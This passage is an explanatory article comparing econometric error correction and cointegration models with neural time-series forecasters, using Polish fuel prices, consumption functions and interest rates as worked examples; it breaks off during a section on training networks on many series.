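# Error correction models against neural forecasters: when built-in mean reversion forecasts better

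## Mean reversion, cointegration and neural forecasters: the basics

An error correction model is a forecasting equation for series that wander over time but do not wander far from each other, such as wholesale and retail fuel prices. When retail prices are unusually high relative to wholesale prices, the equation forecasts a fall in retail prices that is larger when the gap is larger. Economists have worked with such equations since the 1950s and 1960s, and Clive Granger shared the 2003 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for the theory that gave them a sound theoretical justification. A neural forecaster is a network with many adjustable weights that maps a window of past values to future values. It has no built-in long-run relation, so it has to learn any tendency of retail prices to return to their usual level relative to wholesale prices from the data.

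Whether error correction models or neural forecasters predict better depends on how much data there is, how far ahead they forecast, whether the relation between the series stays stable, and whether the networks learn that relation. Understanding these factors requires a few ideas, most of them older than neural forecasting.

### Random walks and mean reversion

Write $y_t$ for the value of a series in period $t$. The simplest series that wanders is the random walk:

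$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a shock, an unpredictable change that averages zero. Each shock affects the level permanently because no term in the equation reverses it. The best forecast of every future value is therefore the latest value. Forecasters call this the no-change or naive forecast.

A mean-reverting series has a level to which it tends to return:

$$y_t - \mu = \rho\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

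Here $\mu$ is the long-run level, and $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of a deviation from $\mu$ that remains after one period. If $\rho = 1$, then $\mu$ cancels and the equation reduces to the random walk.

Future shocks average zero, so a deviation of size $d$ today has an expected size of $\rho d$ after one period, $\rho^2 d$ after two and $\rho^h d$ after $h$. The half-life is the time in which half of the deviation is expected to disappear. Setting $\rho^h = 0.5$ and taking logarithms gives

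$$h = \frac{\log(0.5)}{\log(\rho)}$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ the half-life is one period, for 0.8 it is about 3.1, for 0.95 about 13.5 and for 0.99 about 69. Small changes in $\rho$ matter a lot near one, where moving from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the half-life about five times as long. With only a few years of monthly data, a series with a half-life of 69 months is very hard to tell from a random walk.

Statisticians call a series stationary if, roughly speaking, its average and spread do not change over time. The mean-reverting series above is stationary, but the random walk is not. Many economic series resemble the random walk in that their levels wander while their period-to-period changes are stationary. Statisticians call these series "integrated of order one", or I(1). Unit root tests, the best known of which is the Dickey–Fuller test, check whether the data can rule out $\rho = 1$.

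### From spurious regression to cointegration

Ordinary regression can mislead when series wander. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Time-series Econometrics* (2003), the background paper to Granger's prize, describes an experiment that showed this. In 1974 Granger and Paul Newbold generated unrelated random walks and regressed one on another. The usual significance test indicated a relation far more often than it should have. Two series that each drift for long stretches will often seem to drift together, or in opposite directions, and the standard test does not allow for that. Economists call the result a spurious regression.

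One way to remove the false positives is to regress changes on changes, but this also discards the information in the levels. Last week's changes in the retail and wholesale prices do not show whether retail fuel is currently expensive relative to wholesale, which a forecaster would want to know.

If two series $y_t$ and $x_t$ are both I(1), a weighted difference such as $y_t - \beta x_t$ will normally wander too. Granger looked for exceptions. If the difference is stationary for some value of $\beta$, the two series are cointegrated, which means that each drifts without limit but this difference keeps returning to a stable level.

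Fuel prices in Poland show what this looks like in practice. Totleben (2025), in *Asymmetric Response of Retail Diesel and Gasoline Prices*, collected 913 weekly observations from May 2007 to December 2024, with retail prices averaged over 250 filling stations and wholesale prices from Orlen, the state-owned company that makes most of the country's wholesale sales. Retail gasoline cost as little as 3.34 złoty a liter in January 2009 and as much as 7.97 in June 2022. Neither the retail nor the wholesale price passes a test for stationarity. A regression of one on the other nevertheless gives a tidy relation, in złoty per liter:

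$$\text{retail} = 1.071 + 1.009 \times \text{wholesale}$$

In the long run, the stations pass on wholesale prices almost one for one and add about a złoty. To rule out a spurious regression, Totleben ran a unit root test on the residuals, the part of the price that the equation leaves unexplained. The test statistic was −5.1, which clears the cut-offs for this test. Those cut-offs are stricter than the ordinary ones because fitting the regression makes the residuals look as steady as possible.

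The equilibrium error is the current gap between a series and the value its long-run relation implies. For example, when wholesale gasoline is at 4.00 złoty, the relation implies a retail price of about 5.11. If stations charge 5.50, the equilibrium error is about 0.39.

Economic theory suggests many other candidates. The Nobel Prize's *Statistical Methods for Economic Time Series*, written for the general public, lists exchange rates and price levels, consumption and wealth, dividends and stock prices, and long and short interest rates. There is reason to expect each pair to stay linked in the long run, with a good deal of noise around that link in the short run.

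### The error correction model

An error correction model (ECM) puts the equilibrium error to work as a predictor. For a single series $y_t$, here the retail price, tied to a series $x_t$, here the wholesale price, it reads

$$\Delta y_t = -\lambda\,(y_{t-1} - c - \beta x_{t-1}) + \gamma\,\Delta x_{t-1} + \delta\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The symbol $\Delta$ means the change from the previous period. The bracket is last period's equilibrium error, where $c$ and $\beta$ are the constant and slope of the long-run relation. The adjustment speed $\lambda$ is the share of that error removed in one period. The coefficients $\gamma$ and $\delta$ measure how much recent changes in the two prices carry over into the next change, and $\varepsilon_t$ is again a shock.

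Suppose the retail price is 10 above the level its long-run relation implies, the adjustment speed is 0.2, the wholesale price holds steady, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are zero. In the first period the retail price falls by 0.2 × 10 = 2, which leaves a gap of 8. In the second it falls by 1.6, which leaves 6.4, and the gap then shrinks to 5.1 and 4.1. The gap is a mean-reverting series with $\rho = 1 - \lambda = 0.8$, so its half-life is $\log(0.5)/\log(0.8)$, or about 3.1 periods. A model with the same settings but without the bracketed term would forecast a flat retail price and a gap of 10 forever.

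Reversion is weaker in the Polish data. Totleben estimated that about 8% of a gap in the gasoline price closes each week, a half-life of about eight weeks. The fitted equation accounts for only a fifth of the week-to-week variation in retail gasoline prices. It is fairly typical for reversion to be real but obscured by a lot of other movement.

The equation above also simplifies the market by using a single $\gamma$ for wholesale price increases and decreases. Totleben found that retail gasoline prices respond about 4.4 times as strongly to an increase as to a decrease. American studies disagree on whether such an asymmetry exists. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Borenstein, Cameron and Gilbert found one between wholesale and retail gasoline, whereas Bachmeier and Griffin found none between daily spot prices of gasoline and crude oil. Both teams used error correction models,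 so using this type of model does not by itself settle the question.

Often several series adjust to each other at once. The vector error correction model (VECM) handles them together:

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha\beta' y_{t-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{p-1} \Gamma_j\,\Delta y_{t-j} + \varepsilon_t$$

The symbols now stand for lists and tables of numbers:

- $y_t$ is the list of all $n$ series in period $t$, and $\Delta y_t$ the list of their changes.
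- $\beta$ is an $n \times r$ matrix. Each of its $r$ columns holds the weights of one long-run relation, so $\beta' y_{t-1}$ (the prime means that rows and columns swap places) is the list of last period's $r$ equilibrium errors.
- $\alpha$, also $n \times r$, holds the adjustment coefficients, which set how strongly each series responds to each equilibrium error.
- $\Gamma_j$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of short-run effects from the changes $j$ periods ago, and $p$ is the number of past periods that enter the model.
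- $\varepsilon_t$ is the list of shocks. Constants are left out to keep the formula short.

For Polish gasoline, $y_t$ would contain the retail and wholesale prices, $r$ would be 1, and $\beta$ would hold the weights 1 and −1.009. If only the retail price adjusts, $\alpha$ holds −0.08 and 0. The −0.08 is negative because a retail price above its long-run value has to fall. At least one entry of $\alpha$ must differ from zero, or the gap would not close. By Granger's representation theorem, cointegrated series can be written in this form. If the series have no long-run relation, $r$ is 0, the first term vanishes, and the model contains only changes.

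Two procedures are widely used to estimate the long-run relation. The Engle-Granger procedure fits the relation by ordinary least squares and tests the residuals for stationarity. It then holds the relation fixed while estimating the adjustment speed and the short-run terms. The Johansen procedure estimates all the system's long-run relations jointly by maximum likelihood and uses a sequence of tests to determine how many there are.

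### How a neural forecaster turns a window into a forecast

A neural forecaster starts from a much emptier template:

$$(\hat y_{t+1}, \dots, \hat y_{t+H}) = F_\theta(y_{t-L+1}, \dots, y_t)$$

The network takes a window of the $L$ latest values and forecasts the next $H$ periods, and $\theta$ stands for its weights. To train it, a researcher cuts the historical record into many such windows, compares the network's forecasts with what came next, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average error. The single-equation ECM above has five coefficients, while the two networks released in *$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) have 102 million and 256 million weights.

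The LSTM, short for long short-term memory, processes the window one value at a time. After each value it updates two lists of numbers, which *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (2026) describes as a cell state for long-term information and a hidden state for short-term memory. The central step is

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

where $c_t$ is the cell state and $g_t$ is candidate new content computed from the latest value and the previous hidden state. The forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at every step. They set how much old content stays and how much new content enters. An output gate then decides how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, and after the last value in the window a final layer converts the hidden state into the forecast.

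A transformer takes in the whole window at once and weighs its parts against each other. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, write the simplest version, for a forecast of $y_t$ from the $L$ values before it, as

$$\hat y_t = D \sum_{i=1}^{L} a_i\, v(y_{t-i})$$

The function $v$ and the matrix $D$ are learned in training and then stay fixed. The attention weights $a_i$ are positive, add up to one, and change with every window. The network computes them by scoring each past value for its relevance to the most recent one. A regression gives the value three periods ago the same coefficient every week, whereas a transformer can weight that value heavily in one window and hardly at all in another. Transformers used in practice stack many such steps, add information about the order of the values, and often group neighboring values into "patches"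 to leave fewer items to compare. Meyer and colleagues use patches of 32 periods.

A time series foundation model usually contains a transformer, but its training sets it apart. Its developers train it once on a large collection of unrelated series, and users then apply it to new series, often without retraining. An econometrician would use the Polish price history to estimate $\lambda$. Without retraining, a foundation model takes the same history only as input and its weights stay fixed, so its forecast of how fast gaps close can depend only on that history and on what it learned from other series.

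The forecast therefore depends heavily on which series are in the window. According to Meyer and colleagues, most foundation models take one series at a time. Such a model can forecast the retail price from past retail prices, but it can't use the gap between retail and wholesale prices because the wholesale price isn't in its input. Newer designs remove this limit. The model in *Chronos-2* (2026) alternates between attention along time within each series and attention across a group of related series. TiRex-2, TimesFM-3.0 and Meyer and colleagues' own models alternate in a similar way.

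Meyer and colleagues scale each series so that one network can handle both large and small ones. They subtract a running average, divide by a running measure of spread, and undo both steps on the forecast. After scaling, a one-złoty move in the retail price and a one-złoty move in the wholesale price may differ in size in the network's inputs. Chen and Wang warn that normalization can remove a model's long-run information if it discards levels and scales without restoring them. They add that a flexible model with suitable inputs may still learn the adjustment, even though it does not enforce cointegration.

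A neural network can forecast far ahead in two ways. It can output the whole horizon at once, or it can forecast a stretch, use those forecasts as new input, and continue from there. With the second method, early errors can spread to later periods. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting*, measured errors up to 28.8% higher with this method than when the same kind of network received the true past values at each step.

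### Two meanings of "error correction"

The title of that last paper can mislead readers from econometrics, where the "error" is the equilibrium error and the correction is the movement of prices back toward their long-run relation. In many neural papers, the "error" is a model's own forecast error, and the correction is a learned adjustment to the forecast. Nguyen and colleagues point out this difference and build a network that adjusts another network's forecasts. *TEFL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) feeds a forecaster its recent errors, and *Look Back, Correct Forward* (2026) adds corrections to the output of a frozen network. Huang and colleagues trace this idea to the moving-average terms in older time series models and to the Kalman filter, both of which use past forecast errors to improve the next forecast.

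The forecast error and the equilibrium error can move independently. If an ECM forecasts that the earlier gap of 10 will shrink to 8, and it does, the forecast error is zero, but the equilibrium error is 8, which gives reason to expect a further fall. A model can also make large forecast errors for weeks while retail prices are exactly at the level wholesale prices imply. Only the econometric meaning of "error correction" involves mean reversion, so a neural paper with the term in its title may contain no long-run relation.

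### How to tell whether a forecast is any good

Totleben's equations describe the same weeks used to estimate their coefficients. That is fine for studying how prices adjust, but it is weak evidence about forecasting, because a model can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. A network with millions of weights can nearly memorize its training data. Researchers therefore test forecasts out of sample, estimating the model on an earlier stretch of data and scoring it on a later stretch not used in estimation. Nguyen and colleagues train their forecasting models on the first 70% of each dataset, use the next 10% to choose settings and train the corrector, and report results on the final 20%. Econometricians often move the cut-off forward one period at a time and re-estimate the model at each step, as a forecaster working in real time would.

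The usual score is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Because the MSFE depends on the series' units and volatility, it is easier to interpret when divided by the MSFE of the no-change forecast. A ratio below 1 means the model was more accurate than the no-change forecast, and a ratio above 1 means it was less accurate. Some papers instead report the ratio of root mean squared errors, which is the square root of the MSFE ratio, so an MSFE ratio of 0.81 becomes 0.90.

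The no-change forecast is the right benchmark for any claim of mean reversion because it is the best possible forecast if there is none. It is also hard to beat. Suppose the retail price is 110, the long-run relation implies 100, and the adjustment speed is 0.2. The ECM forecasts 108 and the no-change forecast is 110. If the outcome is 107, the squared errors are 1 for the ECM and 9 for the no-change forecast. If a shock pushes the price to 111, they are 9 and 1. Over many periods with a steady wholesale price, the ratio of the ECM's one-step mean squared error to that of the no-change forecast is $(1+\rho)/2$ if the true coefficients are known. When $\rho$ is 0.8, so that a fifth of every gap closes each period, the ratio is 0.90. Mean reversion then cuts one-step squared error by at most 10%, and by less if the forecaster has to estimate $\lambda$.

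Ratios from different studies do not always share a denominator. On GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, the best of the three foundation models in Chen and Wang's comparison scores 0.485, and Auto-ARIMA, a standard automated statistical method, scores 0.912. Each score is a loss for probability forecasts divided by the loss of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. These scores cannot be read as MSFE ratios against a no-change forecast, because last season's value is much easier to beat than the latest value when a price wanders.

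Information from the future can also leak into a test. Someone who fits the Polish price relation on data up to 2024 and then "forecasts" 2015 has used nine years of prices that no one had at the time. With foundation models the leak can be harder to spot, because the training data may have included the test outcomes. Chen and Wang suggest scoring such models only on outcomes that became available after their documented training cut-off. They also suggest comparing them with stronger benchmarks than a naive forecast, including a VECM wherever cointegration matters.

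## The case for building the long-run relation into the model

Econometricians argue that if two series have a long-run relation, a forecasting model should include it. Economic records are short, so a flexible model may not learn the relation from the data alone. Supporters base the argument on a theorem, a result about how fast estimates improve as data accumulate, a count of parameters and economic theory. They add that people can check such a model coefficient by coefficient. All of these points are open to objections, and econometricians were building models this way before most of the points were made.

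### From Sargan's wages to the 1978 consumption function

Denis Sargan put a long-run term into a model of British wages in 1964. Castle and Hendry (2016), in *Clive W.J. Granger and Cointegration*, give an equation that amounts to

$$\Delta w_t = c + \gamma\,\Delta p_t - \lambda\left[(w_{t-1} - p_{t-1}) - (w-p)^*_{t-1}\right] + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $w$ and $p$ are the logarithms of wages and prices, so $w - p$ is the log of the real wage. The starred term is the level it moves toward, for instance productivity. If real wages are 5% below that level and $\lambda$ is 0.2, wages grow about one percentage point faster than they otherwise would. The idea came from control theory, where engineers keep a machine on course by correcting it in proportion to its deviation.

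In the 1970s many forecasters moved away from modeling the levels of economic series. Large economic models had forecast worse than simple equations that used only a series' own past, and Granger and Newbold, worried about spurious regressions, recommended modeling only changes. David Hendry and Gordon Anderson objected in 1977 that "there are ways to achieve stationarity other than blanket differencing".

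James Davidson, Hendry, Frank Srba and Stephen Yeo gave the best-known example a year later in *Econometric Modelling of the Aggregate Time-Series Relationship between Consumers' Expenditure and Income*. Stock (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Least Squares Estimators of Cointegrating Vectors*, sets out their equation for the United Kingdom. Without its price terms and extra lags, it reads

$$\Delta_4 c_t = \beta\,\Delta_4 i_t - \lambda\,(c_{t-4} - i_{t-4}) + u_t$$

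where $c$ and $i$ are the logarithms of consumption and disposable income and $\Delta_4$ is the change over four quarters.

Rival equations in changes lacked the bracketed term. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and income grows 2% a year. Without the term, consumption grows 1% a year, and a country that starts out consuming 90% of its income consumes about 55% after fifty years. An intercept can prevent this decline at only one growth rate. With the term and $\lambda = 0.1$, the log gap between income and consumption settles at $(1-\beta)g/\lambda$, where $g$ is the growth rate. The gap here is 0.10, so consumption stays near 90% of income.

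Granger did not believe that two wandering series could stay connected in this way, and set out to prove that they could not. According to Castle and Hendry, he instead found the conditions under which they do, and so arrived at cointegration.

### What the representation theorem rules out

Let $z_t = y_t - \beta x_t$ be the gap between two cointegrated series, measured from its average, and suppose that a share $\rho$ of it survives each period, so that $z_t = \rho z_{t-1} + u_t$. Subtracting $z_{t-1}$ from both sides gives

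$$\Delta y_t - \beta\,\Delta x_t = -(1-\rho)\,z_{t-1} + u_t$$

The left side contains only changes, while the right side contains last period's gap, whose coefficient is zero only if $\rho = 1$, in which case the series are not cointegrated. So if the series are cointegrated, last period's gap must help predict the change in $y$, the change in $x$, or both. *Co-Integration and Error Correction* (Engle and Granger, 1987) proves this for any number of series and relations.

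Adding a few more past changes does not replace the missing error correction term, because changes do not show how far the series are from their long-run relation. Engle and Granger conclude that a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each series from the recent past of all of them, is misspecified if it uses only the changes in cointegrated series.

The theorem still allows models in levels. A VAR in levels includes $y_{t-1}$ and $x_{t-1}$ separately, so it can reproduce the gap, and with enough data its estimates come to satisfy the long-run constraints even when they are not imposed. Engle and Granger say only that imposing the constraints may make the estimates more efficient and improve forecasts several steps ahead. A network that receives both price levels is in much the same position as the VAR in levels. Chen and Wang also acknowledge that a model in changes alone may forecast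 short-run movements well.

Tests can also miss cointegration when it is present. Engle and Granger simulated cointegrated pairs with 100 observations, equivalent to 25 years of quarterly data. At the 5% significance level, the test they recommend detected the relation in only 11% of samples when a tenth of the gap closed each period, and in 31% when a fifth closed. In a second design with strong short-run dynamics, the detection rates rose to 61% and 90%. A forecaster who includes the long-run term only when a test supports it will often omit it when it belongs in the model, especially if reversion is slow.

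### Superconsistency

If the relation does exist, its coefficients take surprisingly little data to estimate. Least squares looks for the slope $b$ that makes the residuals smallest. For any $b$, the residual is

$$y_t - b\,x_t = z_t + (\beta - b)\,x_t$$

The gap $z_t$ keeps returning to its average, while $x_t$ wanders farther and farther. Even a small error in $b$ eventually produces very large residuals, so a long sample gives a precise estimate of $b$.

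The rate follows from the formula for the estimation error:

$$\hat\beta - \beta = \frac{\sum x_t z_t}{\sum x_t^2}$$

In an ordinary regression with a stationary $x$ unrelated to $z$, the denominator grows in proportion to the sample size $T$ and the numerator in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. If $x$ is a random walk, it typically reaches a distance of order $\sqrt{T}$ from its start, so its squares add up to order $T^2$. The numerator is only of order $T$, so the error shrinks like $1/T$, and four times as much data cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. Econometricians call this superconsistency, and Stock proved it for cointegrated series. Correlation between $x$ and $z$ would bias an ordinary regression however long the sample, but here the bias shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

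Superconsistency does not extend to the adjustment speed $\lambda$, which the forecaster estimates by regressing the change in $y$ on last period's gap. Because the gap is stationary, the sum of its squares grows only in proportion to $T$. The error in the estimate of $\lambda$ therefore shrinks at the usual $\sqrt{T}$ rate, much more slowly than the error in the long-run relation. However, Engle and Granger proved that, because the long-run estimate is superconsistent, using it in place of the true relation does not make the estimate of $\lambda$ less precise in large samples.

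A fast convergence rate also doesn't guarantee a good estimate in a short sample. In one of Stock's simulations, the true coefficient was 1 and the adjustment speed was 0.5. The estimates averaged 0.83 with 25 observations, 0.91 with 50, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 200. The bias roughly halves each time the sample doubles, as the theory predicts, but it is 17% with 25 observations. The bias is also larger when adjustment is slower. With a speed of 0.2 and 200 observations, Stock's approximation gives an average of about 0.93.

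Real data can make the long-run relation even harder to estimate. Stock and Watson (1993), in *A Simple Estimator of Cointegrating Vectors in Higher Order Integrated Systems*, estimated how American demand for money responds to income. With data from 1900 to 1989, they found that a 1% rise in income raises money demand by between 0.88% and 1.06%, a 95% confidence interval narrow enough to be useful. When they used only the roughly four decades of postwar data, the estimates were unstable and had large sampling uncertainty.

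### Counting parameters

A VECM with three series, one long-run relation and one lagged change has 17 parameters, not counting the variances and covariances of the shocks. It has 3 adjustment coefficients, 3 intercepts and 9 short-run coefficients, which measure the effect of each series on itself and on the other two. The long-run relation adds 2 weights, because the third only sets the scale.

By comparison, an LSTM with the same three inputs and 32 hidden units, which is small by current standards, has 4,707 parameters. Its three gates and the step that computes the candidate content each need 32 × (3 + 32 + 1) = 1,152, for a total of 4,608. The final layer, which produces three forecasts, adds 99.

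| Model for three series | Parameters |
|---|---|
| VAR in changes, one lag | 12 |
| VECM, one relation, one lagged change | 17 |
| VAR in levels, two lags | 21 |
| LSTM, 32 hidden units | 4,707 |

Twenty-five years of quarterly data on three series amount to 300 numbers. The VECM has about 17 parameters to estimate from them, and the LSTM has about 4,800. With that many parameters, a network can fit the noise in the training data as easily as the pull toward equilibrium.

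Engle and Granger's own consumption equation shows how many coefficients a restriction can remove. Using quarterly American data from 1947 to 1981, they estimated an unrestricted equation for the change in consumption with 11 coefficients. Their final version had three, which were a constant and the coefficients on the gap and one lagged change in income. Two more, in the long-run relation, had been estimated beforehand. After allowing for the number of coefficients, the typical residual was slightly smaller in the short equation (0.0108 against 0.0109), so the eight extra coefficients evidently did not improve the fit. This is weak evidence about forecasting, because they chose the short equation on the same data.

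The table also shows that cointegration itself accounts for little of the reduction in parameters. The VECM has only four fewer parameters than the VAR in levels, and nearly all of the difference from the LSTM comes from assuming that the dynamics are linear and involve few lags. The VECM also becomes large as series are added. With twenty series, one cointegrating relation and one lagged change, it has 459 parameters, 400 of which are short-run coefficients.

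A raw parameter count also overstates the problem with networks, because early stopping and penalties on large weights limit how much of a network's flexibility training uses. Pretraining changes the comparison more. Chen and Wang observe that it partly replaces estimating many parameters on one dataset with learning shared patterns from a large collection. A foundation model used without retraining estimates no parameters at all on the 300 numbers. The parsimony argument is therefore strong against a network trained from scratch on a short record, but much weaker against one pretrained on a collection that includes series that behave similarly.

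### Theory as outside information

Economic theory can supply information about the long run that a short sample doesn't contain. A household can't spend more than it earns forever, so consumption and income should not drift apart without limit. In financial markets, arbitrage similarly limits the gap between long and short interest rates. An investor can hold a 20-year bond or keep buying one-month Treasury bills, and if the bond's expected advantage kept growing, investors would buy bonds until it shrank. Engle and Granger show that if the expected advantage is a constant premium for risk, the long and short rates are cointegrated with a coefficient of exactly 1.

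The data alone would not have given a coefficient of 1. In monthly figures from 1952 to 1982, regressing the long rate on the short rate gives a slope of 0.785, and only about 6% of a gap closes each month. This slow adjustment may be one reason the slope is low, since Stock's simulations suggest that it tends to bias such estimates toward zero. A forecaster who trusts the theory can set the coefficient to 1, while a network trained on the two interest rates has to learn it from the same thirty years of data.

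The theory may be wrong, and more data will not correct a coefficient that the forecaster has imposed. If the true coefficient were 0.785 and the forecaster imposed 1, a rise of ten percentage points in the short rate would shift the supposed gap by about two points, and the model would forecast a correction that would not happen. Davidson and colleagues imposed a coefficient of 1 between consumption and income. Stock points out that the coefficient should be below 1 if bequests are a luxury, that is, if richer households set aside a larger share of their income for heirs.

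Theory also implies relations that the data do not support. If money changes hands at a stable rate, the stock of money and national income in current dollars should be cointegrated. Engle and Granger tested four measures of money and found support only for M2, where just one of two versions of the test was significant at the 5% level. They also found no cointegration between American wages and prices, though they said adding productivity, the third element in the British wage model, might change this result. Granger had a similar complaint about a theory-based gap that Hendry used for British money demand, and Castle and Hendry concede that the gap did wander.

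So theory is most useful where the mechanism is strong and directly implies the coefficient, as with two prices for nearly the same good. In other cases, it is better to test the coefficient that theory suggests, or to use it as a starting value and revise it with the data.

### Coefficients that people can challenge

In Engle and Granger's consumption equation, the coefficient on the gap is −0.14, so consumption closes about 14% of the gap each quarter. An economist can ask whether that is plausible, whether it should be the same in recessions, and whether consumption or income adjusts. The gap has no significant effect in their companion equation for income, which suggests that consumption adjusts. John Campbell used a broader measure of consumption and a narrower measure of income, and found that the gap does predict income. His explanation was that people save more when they expect their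 income to fall. These two readings imply different forecasts for income, and more data could decide between them.

Economists have scrutinized the 1978 equation in this way for decades. *The DHSY Consumption Function*, a teaching note whose title uses the initials of the equation's four authors, works out the steady state and finds that without an intercept, the gap between income and consumption vanishes when growth is zero, so households in a stagnant economy would save nothing. *Reinterpreting the DHSY (1978) consumption function with hindsight* argues that leaving out the intercept biases the error correction term, making it significant and negative, and that the term has no sound theoretical justification. If that is right, the best-known coefficient in this literature is partly an artifact. Critics could find the problem because the equation was short enough to solve by hand.

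A transformer has no single weight that corresponds to $\lambda$, and Chen and Wang caution against reading its attention weights as tests of whether one series helps to predict another. A user can still raise the retail price in the input and see how the forecast changes, but each such test covers only one input window.

Readable coefficients do not make forecasts accurate, though, and they can give readers false confidence in an economic explanation. Pollock, in *Consumption and Income*, found that fluctuations in British consumption growth tend to come before similar fluctuations in income growth, contrary to the common assumption that spending follows income. An equation with a plausible adjustment speed may describe household behavior badly and still forecast well, or the reverse.

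### Foundation and diffusion models

Chen and Wang's November 2026 review makes the current version of this case. None of the designs it covers, which include pretrained foundation models and diffusion models, enforces cointegration. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a possible future path remains. Repeating this gives a range of futures for several series at once. Applied to the Polish fuel market, a model without cointegration built in could generate futures in which stations sell gasoline far below the wholesale price for years, unless it had learned from data that this does not happen. A correctly specified VECM keeps the gap between the two prices stationary in every path it simulates, however far the prices move.

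Chen and Wang therefore advise using a VECM as the benchmark where a long-run relation has to hold, which leaves open whether the VECM forecasts better than the newer methods. They also suggest combining the newer architectures with error correction terms, and describe the newer methods as adding to the forecaster's options, not replacing econometric structure. However, the guarantee is useful only while the relation holds. If fuel stations' usual margin changes for good, the VECM keeps pulling its forecasts back toward the old one.

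## The case for letting a network learn the dynamics

A network has no fixed long-run relation that can go out of date. Given the past levels of retail and wholesale prices, it can still reproduce an ECM's pull toward equilibrium, and it can also represent kinds of adjustment that a linear ECM rules out. All this is hard to learn from a short record, but supporters of neural forecasters have more recently argued that a network can also learn from thousands of other series.

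### An ECM as a special case of a network

The single-equation ECM forecasts a change in $y$. Adding last period's level to both sides turns it into a forecast of the level:

$$\hat y_t = \lambda c + (1-\lambda+\delta)\,y_{t-1} - \delta\,y_{t-2} + (\lambda\beta+\gamma)\,x_{t-1} - \gamma\,x_{t-2}$$

The ECM's forecast can be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of four past levels. For Polish gasoline, leaving out the short-run terms, next week's retail price is 0.086 plus 0.92 times this week's retail price plus 0.081 times this week's wholesale price. With retail at 5.50 złoty and wholesale at 4.00, the forecast is 5.47. The fall of 0.03 is 8% of the 0.39 gap, just as in the ECM's usual form. A network can learn these three numbers as ordinary weights without calculating the gap.

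Writing this equation as an ECM does not restrict it. The ECM and the weighted sum both have five coefficients, and any five weights correspond to some ECM as long as $\lambda$ is not zero. The ECM becomes more restrictive than a regression in levels when the forecaster fixes $\beta$ at 1, drops lags, or assumes that several series have only one or two long-run relations. Compared with a network, the ECM's main restriction is that it is linear.

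A model's expected squared forecast error has three parts: error from future shocks, which no model can predict; misspecification error, which arises because the model has the wrong form; and estimation error, which arises because the sample is finite. A network that can reproduce every ECM has a misspecification error no larger than that of the best ECM. Building in the long-run relation can therefore help only by reducing estimation error. This advantage shrinks as data accumulate, while the error from imposing a wrong relation remains.

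This argument assumes that the network can produce the required weights, which is not guaranteed. If $\delta$ is 0.2, the ECM puts a weight of −0.2 on the retail price two weeks ago. The simple attention step described earlier cannot do this with a linear $v$, because its weights are positive and it applies the same $v$ and $D$ to every past value. Two such steps side by side can do it if one concentrates on the latest week and the other concentrates on the week before and has its own output matrix with the opposite sign. Chen and Wang describe an attention-based model by Antolín-Díaz and Rubio-Ramírez that contains the ordinary VAR as a special case, but caution against assuming the same of transformers in general. Training also has to find the right weights, and there is evidence that foundation models underuse related series.

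### Gaps that nobody has a reason to close

Suppose grain sells at two ports, and shipping a ton between them costs \$5. If the prices differ by \$4, no trader gains from shipping, so nothing pushes the prices together. If they differ by \$8, traders buy at the cheaper port and sell at the other until the gap falls to about \$5. In 1997 Nathan Balke and Thomas Fomby introduced the term threshold cointegration for this kind of adjustment. In one version of their model, the gap follows a random walk inside a band and, when outside it, moves back toward the band's edge. The prices are still cointegrated, because the gap cannot drift far beyond the band, but the adjustment speed depends on the size of the gap.

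Write $z$ for the gap, and let half of any excess over \$5 disappear each week. A gap of \$4 then has an expected size of \$4 next week. A gap of \$8 exceeds the shipping cost by \$3, so it shrinks by \$1.50. Now fit a linear ECM to a record with equal numbers of \$4 and \$8 gaps, in both directions. The model has one adjustment speed for all of them, and least squares sets it at

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{4 \times 0 + 8 \times 1.5}{4^2 + 8^2} = \frac{12}{80} = 0.15$$

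| Gap today | Expected gap next week | Linear ECM forecast |
|---|---|---|
| \$4 | \$4.00 | \$3.40 |
| \$8 | \$6.50 | \$6.80 |
| \$15 | \$10.00 | \$12.75 |

The ECM forecasts that the small gap will narrow, even though no trader has a reason to close it. After an unusually large shock, the correction it forecasts is too slow, and its forecast of the gap is \$2.75 too high.

A network needs only two hidden units to get all three rows right. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The expected change in the gap is

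$$-0.5\,\max(0,\; z-5) + 0.5\,\max(0,\; -z-5)$$

and each of the two $\max$ terms is one ReLU.

Econometricians can estimate this kind of adjustment too. Chen and Wang list threshold error correction models among the established extensions of the VAR, so the example is evidence against linear ECMs, not against long-run relations. But econometricians have to choose the shape of the adjustment in advance, and a band is only one possibility. Polish stations respond more strongly to wholesale price increases than to decreases, which requires a different equation. A network can fit either shape, or both at once.

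A network that has to discover the regimes for itself still needs enough observations in each one, as Chen and Wang point out for threshold models. Large gaps are rare almost by definition. If the largest gap on record is \$8, the network's forecast for a gap of \$15 is an extrapolation and may not be sensible.

### Training on many series at once

When each record is short, a researcher can combine several. For example, a researcher might have retail and wholesale fuel prices for 50 countries, with 100 weeks for each. If gaps close at the same speed everywhere and the shocks are independent, the 50 records contain as much information about that speed as a single record of 5,000 weeks. The standard error of the estimate is then about a seventh of the one from a single country's data. The gain is smaller in practice, because a jump in the price of crude oil affects all 50 countries in the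 same week.

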